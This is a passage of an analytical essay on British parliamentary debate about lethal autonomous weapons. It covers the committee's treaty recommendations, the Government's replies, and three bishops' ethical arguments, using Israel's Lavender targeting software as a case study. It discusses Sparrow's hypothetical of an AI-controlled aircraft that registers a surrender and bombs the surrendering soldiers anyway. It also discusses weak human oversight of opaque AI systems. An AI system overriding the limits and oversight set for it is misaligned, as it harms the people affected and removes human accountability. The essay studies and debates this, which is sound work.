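The committee called for "swift agreement of an effective international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons and wanted Britain to be a leader in the effort. Members left open whether the instrument should be a binding treaty, because they cared more about getting states to agree on what makes a weapon lawful. This recommendation was the closest to what Croft had asked for in 2022. Hamilton had agreed to it, but told the House he was "absolutely certain" that nothing would happen.

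Ministers did not answer directly in their written response. They listed what Britain had done at the UN, including co-sponsoring draft articles in March 2023 and agreeing that the expert group under the CCW should "formulate a set of elements of an instrument" by 2025. Minto was blunter in the debate, saying that the Government did not support the call for a swift agreement, which he said would be "a gift to our adversaries".

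Ministers also insisted that the CCW was the right place for talks. Coyle had told the committee a year earlier that the CCW works by consensus, so any one state can block progress, and that Russia was doing most of the blocking. She wanted to move the talks to the UN General Assembly, where all states take part. The Government said it feared that adversaries would use a treaty to restrict Britain, yet it preferred a forum in which Russia could prevent one. That preference makes sense if ministers were in no hurry for a treaty, but it is hard to reconcile with their promise to lead.

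Coyle argued that a treaty would have some value even if Russia stayed out. She said treaties on landmines and cluster munitions had made those weapons harder to justify, although some major powers never joined. She also recalled that Britain had at first opposed the Arms Trade Treaty and later championed it. Lisvane pointed out that her work on that treaty had taken nearly ten years.

The UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross wanted a binding agreement by 2026, and Clement-Jones asked Minto whether the Government would respond positively. Minto said he had no time to answer all of Clement-Jones's questions and would write to him.

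### Nuclear weapons and public consent

The committee wanted Britain to lead efforts to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications. Lisvane conceded that machine learning could improve early warning, but he feared that it would shorten the time for decisions and that people would mistake its statistical correlations for facts, which is an example of automation bias.

The Government repeated its commitment to "human political control" of nuclear weapons and said it was encouraging other nuclear states to match it. It did not agree to seek a ban on AI in these systems. Its pledge guarantees that a prime minister would make the final decision, but does not rule out basing that decision on a warning from AI.

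The committee also told ministers to secure public confidence and democratic endorsement. According to UK Parliament, this means better public understanding, a larger role for Parliament in decisions and lasting public trust. Croft had wanted a public debate in 2022, and Helen-Ann Hartley, Bishop of Newcastle, raised the issue of public confidence in April 2024. Browne, a committee member, also supported the idea. At the hearing Cocksworth chaired, he noted that Britain had held no public consultation on these weapons and suggested developing ethical research alongside the technology, as had happened with bioengineering. Ramchurn said his main recommendation was to fund a body to hold such conversations.

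Ministers replied that it was "not widespread practice within Defence to engage with the public at large". They pointed instead to the ethics panel, public events and work with academics and campaigners. They accepted that Parliament should hold them to account, but Lisvane complained that they had made no effort to show how.

The Government was more accommodating on several technical points:

| What the committee wanted | What the Government said | Result |
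|---|---|---|
| Operators trained to understand and override weapons | Agreed, and was exploring licences for military AI operators | Accepted |
| Minutes and membership of the ethics panel published | Published them by April 2024 | Accepted |
| The panel's remit extended to autonomous weapons | The existing remit already covered them | Accepted in principle |
| A set threshold for repeating legal reviews of weapons that keep learning | Would review again after "material changes", but did not define them | Sidestepped |
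| New standards for testing autonomous weapons | Would review existing standards and update them if necessary | Partly accepted |
| An independent committee to overhaul AI procurement | Would examine options, possibly including one | Left open |
| Annual figures for defence spending on AI | Too hard to separate from wider programmes | Not accepted |

If the ethics panel was always free to discuss autonomous weapons, its remit does not explain why it had not done so by the time Taddeo gave evidence. In April, Minto put spending on AI research at more than £54 million in the previous year, and spending on other activities involving AI at perhaps £400 million. Lord Stevens, who did not sit on the committee, sided with the ministry because he expected AI to become impossible to separate from everything else the ministry buys.

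### The debate of June 2026

The UN Secretary-General had wanted a treaty by 2026. The Archbishop of Canterbury's debate on AI and society took place on 5 June that year. According to UK Defence Journal, Baroness Helic pressed ministers for international controls, saying that autonomous weapons might mark as significant a threshold as the arrival of nuclear arms, but that they were cheap, easy to mass-produce and hard to contain.

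Her comparison shows how urgent the problem is, but also why a treaty would be hard to enforce. Lisvane had told Taddeo in 2023 that inspectors can detect the heavy industry needed to make plutonium, whereas someone could build an autonomous weapon in a suburban shed. Van Diggelen had warned that it would be very difficult even to prove that an enemy had used a weapon in fully autonomous mode, because this leaves no trace, unlike the use of a chemical weapon. Taddeo doubted that a shed could produce anything to rival a state's weapons, and did not think a law was pointless because offenders were hard to catch. She said that people where she came from still locked their doors, even though burglaries were common and the police rarely caught the burglars.

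## Do the bishops' arguments from just war and human dignity hold up?

A treaty would regulate what states do with autonomous weapons, but it would not give the reasons why a person ought to be in charge of them. Three bishops tried to give those reasons. Helen-Ann Hartley argued from moral responsibility, Martin Seeley from the assumptions that developers build into software, and Christopher Cocksworth from the belief that God made human beings in his image.

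### Hartley on responsibility

Hartley spoke in the Lords on 19 April 2024, with Cocksworth present. Her main argument, in the text Church in Parliament published, comes to this:

1. Forces fight a war justly only if human beings are morally responsible for each use of force.
2. A machine has "no moral capacity and too much opacity", so it cannot carry that responsibility.
3. A person must therefore be responsible for each action that involves AI.

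She did not oppose the weapons themselves. She thought AI opened up military possibilities "that cannot be refused", and that systems designed according to military culture could, at best, reduce or even eliminate harm to civilians. She feared a "cultural rewiring" in which people who work with these systems gradually stop feeling responsible for the results.

Hartley also wanted human values, "including virtue", built in during development. This makes better sense if the virtue belongs to the designers, who might need courage to say that a weapon is not ready, since a thing with no moral capacity cannot have virtues. She was especially worried about cases where justice and a "utilitarian calculus" give different answers. The Earl of Erroll raised such a case later in the debate when he asked how anyone would tell a drone how much collateral damage to allow (Parallel Parliament).

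### Where the 37,000 targets came from

The 37,000 potential targets that Hartley cited and the officer's remark that "the machine did it coldly" come from Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation that +972 Magazine and Local Call published 16 days before the debate. Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, software that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. People who scored above a threshold became potential targets. The number of potential targets changed with the threshold and peaked at 37,000. One officer said they lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets.

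The officer Hartley quoted was praising the software. He told Abraham that he trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that everyone there had lost people on 7 October. Hartley used his words as a warning, which is fair because killing that feels easier may also happen more often, but her listeners could not have known that he meant them as praise.

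The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied most of this. It told the Guardian that it used no AI system that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must check each target independently. The IDF (2024) later added, in a statement it was still updating in October 2026, that being in the database cannot be the sole basis for targeting someone and that a commander decides on every strike.

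The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with the military's own publicity. Human Rights Watch (2024) found a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". It believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The evidence on how carefully people checked the results is weaker. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless*, suggests that the military was describing how the process should work, while the officers were describing what happened in practice. A former military lawyer named Cox objected in a comment beneath the article that Elliott had taken anonymous sources at face value. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot settle the matter without access to the systems.

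### What 20 seconds of review can do

One of Abraham's sources said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. Opinio Juris' *Lavender Unveiled* (2024) quotes the officer as saying he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The military did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure, according to Elliott.

At 20 seconds per name, one reviewer would get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days, and ten reviewers could finish on their third day. If they spent an hour on each person instead, the same ten would need more than 460 working days. This calculation is only an illustration, because 37,000 was a peak and nobody has shown that reviewers went through the whole list at this pace.

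The content of the check matters as much as its length. According to Abraham, officers had tested a sample of several hundred names and found Lavender right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it did not belong to a militant group's armed wing. Officers spent most of the 20 seconds confirming that the target was a man. That would have caught few of the errors, since the people Lavender wrongly flagged included police officers, civil defence workers and men who shared a militant's name. A shortage of time does not fully explain such brief checks. The officer said he did dozens of them a day, and three dozen would take 12 minutes. Another source said that for a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it".

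On this account, a person approved the targets without any real control over who was on the list. Church Times' *AI-enabled weapons systems need human values, says Bishop of Newcastle* (2024) reported that the Earl of Minto, replying to the debate for the government, said British forces would always have context-appropriate human involvement "and, therefore, meaningful human control, responsibility, and accountability". But the officers who used Lavender were involved too, so human involvement does not by itself ensure meaningful control.

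The example only partly supports Hartley's argument, though. Lavender only recommended targets, and even Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons, says it is not an autonomous weapon. The officers' accounts also don't show that AI left nobody responsible. If the accounts are accurate, commanders chose the threshold, dropped the requirement to check the software's reasons, and allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. An inquiry could find out who made those decisions. The fixed allowance is, however, a good example of the calculus that worried Hartley, because it settles proportionality before anyone has looked at the house. The IDF says its rules forbid this and require a separate assessment for every strike.

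### Who answers for a machine's decision?

Hartley showed that a machine cannot be responsible for a killing. To make her case against autonomous weapons, she would also have to show that these weapons stop people from being responsible. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow offers an argument for that in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It has registered the surrender and perhaps calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow asks whom a court should try for the killings.

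The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But a system that learns from experience may do things they neither predicted nor encouraged, and Sparrow compares blaming them for that to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, like an officer who orders artillery fire that might land off target. But the more autonomously the weapon chooses its targets, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its choices. Punishing the machine would be pointless unless it could suffer. Sparrow likens such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to be held responsible for what they do. He argues that using these weapons would be wrong because a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for each death. Philosophers call the absence of such a person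 the responsibility gap.

Hartley needs something like this argument, but it covers fewer weapons than she was talking about. Sparrow thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 were comparable to other long-range weapons, and a responsibility gap arises only when software acts on something like reasons of its own. A drone that attacks anything resembling a stored picture of a rifleman does not do that, so if it kills a shepherd, the officer who sent it into a valley full of shepherds is to blame.

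In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command can solve the problem. That seems right for most weapons. A court can hold a commander responsible for deciding to use a weapon without holding them responsible for the target it selected. An officer who releases a weapon without knowing what it is likely to attack has been reckless, even if no one can explain why it selected a particular victim. Sparrow's worry about unfairness still applies to an officer who could not have known, or who was not free to refuse.

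This makes "opacity" the more useful half of Hartley's phrase, since a landmine has no moral capacity either. Gunners know roughly how far a shell can stray, so an officer can judge whether a school is too close, but the users of a learning system may have no comparable idea of its likely errors. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents, software that can carry out long tasks by itself. If the intentions of developers and commanders cannot explain what an agent did, then their judgment beforehand did not serve the purpose people wanted human judgment to serve. The article adds that people could supervise such agents only through another AI tool, whose interpretations they would also have to trust. Hartley's argument is therefore strong against a weapon whose errors nobody can predict, but weak against one that its users understand well.

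### Seeley's war crimes by design

Seeley had raised military AI six weeks earlier, in a foreign affairs debate. Church in Parliament has the text, and the argument runs:

1. Machines that take over decisions will act on "the moral assumptions with which they have been fed".
2. Developers can supply bad assumptions without meaning to.
3. Developers of offensive weapons therefore need enough moral understanding to avoid designing algorithms that "risk committing war crimes in our name".

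Reporting on Lavender provided an example a month later. Someone who had worked with the team that trained it told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data, which made the software more likely to pick out civilians by mistake. Careless labelling would have been enough to put rescue workers at risk, even if nobody had decided to target them.

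Seeley's first premise needs correcting, however. As Human Rights Watch explains, algorithms develop a learning system's assumptions from the training data, and programmers do not write them out explicitly. A morally serious developer could still build a dangerous weapon by failing to test what it had learned. The premise is also hard to reconcile with the responsibility gap. If a weapon acts on what its makers fed into it, they may well be to blame. The gap appears only when the weapon does something else, so the two arguments can both be right, but about different weapons.

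Seeley warned only about using AI to attack and acknowledged its "huge potential" in defence. That distinction is hard to apply to a drone that can defend a trench one day and attack one the next.

If machines act on what people put into them, engineers could also program them to follow the laws of war. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has long argued that robots might obey those laws better than soldiers do. A robot does not fear for its life, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain, and it does not take revenge. Arkin's argument requires only that robots behave better than frightened and angry people. The Israeli officer who preferred the machine to a grieving soldier made much the same case. Lord Houghton likewise told the House that he did not want to deny British forces the benefits of "ethical autonomy" (Parallel Parliament).

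Gaza is a discouraging precedent for Arkin's argument, though not a direct test of it, because people carried out the attacks. According to RUSI, the evidence suggests that the Israeli military used AI more for speed than for accuracy. The software felt no anger, but its restraint depended on a threshold set by people who may have been angry, and Elliott thinks it became a means of revenge.

Arkin could still be right about some weapon in some kind of fighting. Suppose trials showed that soldiers clearing a building kill ten civilians on average and a machine kills four. Hartley has already accepted that such weapons might spare civilians, so she could not call this one worse. She could ask who is responsible for the four deaths. But if an officer knew the trial results, chose the building and could call off the attack, Hartley's argument gives little reason to refuse the machine, and refusing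 it would lead to six more civilian deaths on average.

### Cocksworth on judgment and mercy

Cocksworth gave his own reasons after leaving the Lords, in The Living Church's *AI — Not Made in the Image & Likeness of God*. He wrote that serving on the weapons committee had reinforced the moral position he brought to it. His argument is the most openly theological:

1. God made human beings in his image, able to judge wisely and called to answer for what they do.
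2. Machines only calculate.
3. Decisions about killing people require judgment, including the capacity for mercy.
4. To pass such decisions to a machine is therefore "a denial of humanity".

The contrast between human judgment and mechanical "reckoning" comes from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. Cocksworth took it from Nicole Kunkel's forthcoming book on autonomous weapons. In his view, judgment depends on seeing the whole situation, and it includes empathy and a God-given freedom "to do otherwise".

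A non-believer cannot accept the first premise as he words it, but can accept that people are responsible for their actions, whatever made them capable of responsibility. The dignity of the person targeted does not have to rest on Genesis either. Sparrow, who draws on Kant's idea of respect for persons, writes that if nobody can be responsible for killing our enemies, we treat them "like vermin". Cocksworth warns that projecting human features onto machines comes close to idolatry. That charge has no real secular equivalent, but a non-believer can share the practical worry behind it, that people who call a calculation "intelligence" may trust it too much.

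The claim that machines only reckon is easier to challenge, because it is partly a prediction about what software will be unable to do, and such predictions go out of date quickly. If a system learned to recognise surrender as reliably as a good officer, it would matter little to the man surrendering whether it was judging or reckoning. A believer can say that the two differ in kind, however well the machine performs. Some secular philosophers agree, including Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who hold that nobody can turn moral reasoning into code and that machines cannot act for the right reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects their argument, along with Sparrow's, and maintains that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle.

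Cocksworth's best argument is about mercy, and it doesn't depend on theology. The laws of war generally allow a soldier to shoot an enemy fighter who poses no threat at that moment, such as a sentry asleep at his post, but the soldier may decide not to. Nothing would stop Arkin's ideal robot from firing, because the shot is lawful. Engineers could program an exception for sleeping sentries, but a soldier can spare someone for a reason that no engineer thought of. However, the freedom to do otherwise also allows soldiers to murder prisoners, and Cocksworth lists mercy among its results without mentioning revenge. He offers no evidence on the factual question of whether human discretion saves more lives than it takes.

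A further difficulty is that Cocksworth's argument may also apply to ordinary weapons. A reply to Sparrow's *Robots and respect* (2016), also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), describes his case as resting on the claim that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy fighters. The reply finds no real difference in this respect between autonomous weapons and those that armies already accept. Gunners who shell a map reference do not look at the people there and consider sparing them. If Cocksworth's argument rules out every killing without an individual judgment, it also rules out much artillery, though he does not suggest this. His essay explains why human control matters but not how much of it a weapon needs, and he admits that what it means for each weapon is "a complex matter in practice".

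### What better technology could not fix

Two stories about surrender illustrate different kinds of objection. In the story Earl Attlee told the House, a drone fails to detect that the tank crews around their campfires have surrendered. In Sparrow's, the aircraft detects the soldiers' surrender and bombs them anyway. Better sensors and training might prevent the error in Attlee's story. They might also correct the labelling errors that concern Seeley, and careful testing could reduce the opacity that concerns Hartley. An opponent who relies on these faults may have to drop the objection once engineers fix them.

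Improved sensors would not make a machine answerable for a death. Sparrow discusses machines advanced enough to suffer and deserve punishment, though he doubts they will ever exist. He says such machines would be moral persons, and an army that sent them to fight would be risking lives much as it does with human soldiers. Greater accuracy would not give a machine the freedom to spare a lawful target either.

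The "cultural rewiring" that Hartley feared could get worse as the software improves. One of Abraham's sources said that officers went ahead without being sure the machine was right, because they knew that "statistically it's fine". If Lavender had been 99% accurate, officers would have had even less reason to check, but a list of 37,000 would still have contained 370 wrong names. This is Hartley's most durable point, and it applies to software that only recommends targets as much as to weapons that fire by themselves.

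### How far the bishops would go

The bishops reached different conclusions about policy. Croft wanted a treaty to ban some uses of AI in war. Hartley stressed that the committee's report, for all its caution, "does say 'proceed'", and she was reassured by the Government's statement that nobody can delegate accountability to a machine (Church in Parliament). Ministers could say they already met her demand for a responsible person behind each action, since a commander who sets a weapon's limits in advance is responsible for what it does within them. But they could not claim to provide the live supervision Croft had asked for.

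Seeley backed higher defence spending and asked the Foreign Secretary to help keep the treaties that govern war "fit for purpose", but did not propose a new one (Church in Parliament). Cocksworth's argument comes closest to requiring a ban, though his essay does not call for one. If handing a machine the decision to kill someone is a denial of humanity, it is hard to see how limits set the night before could make it acceptable.
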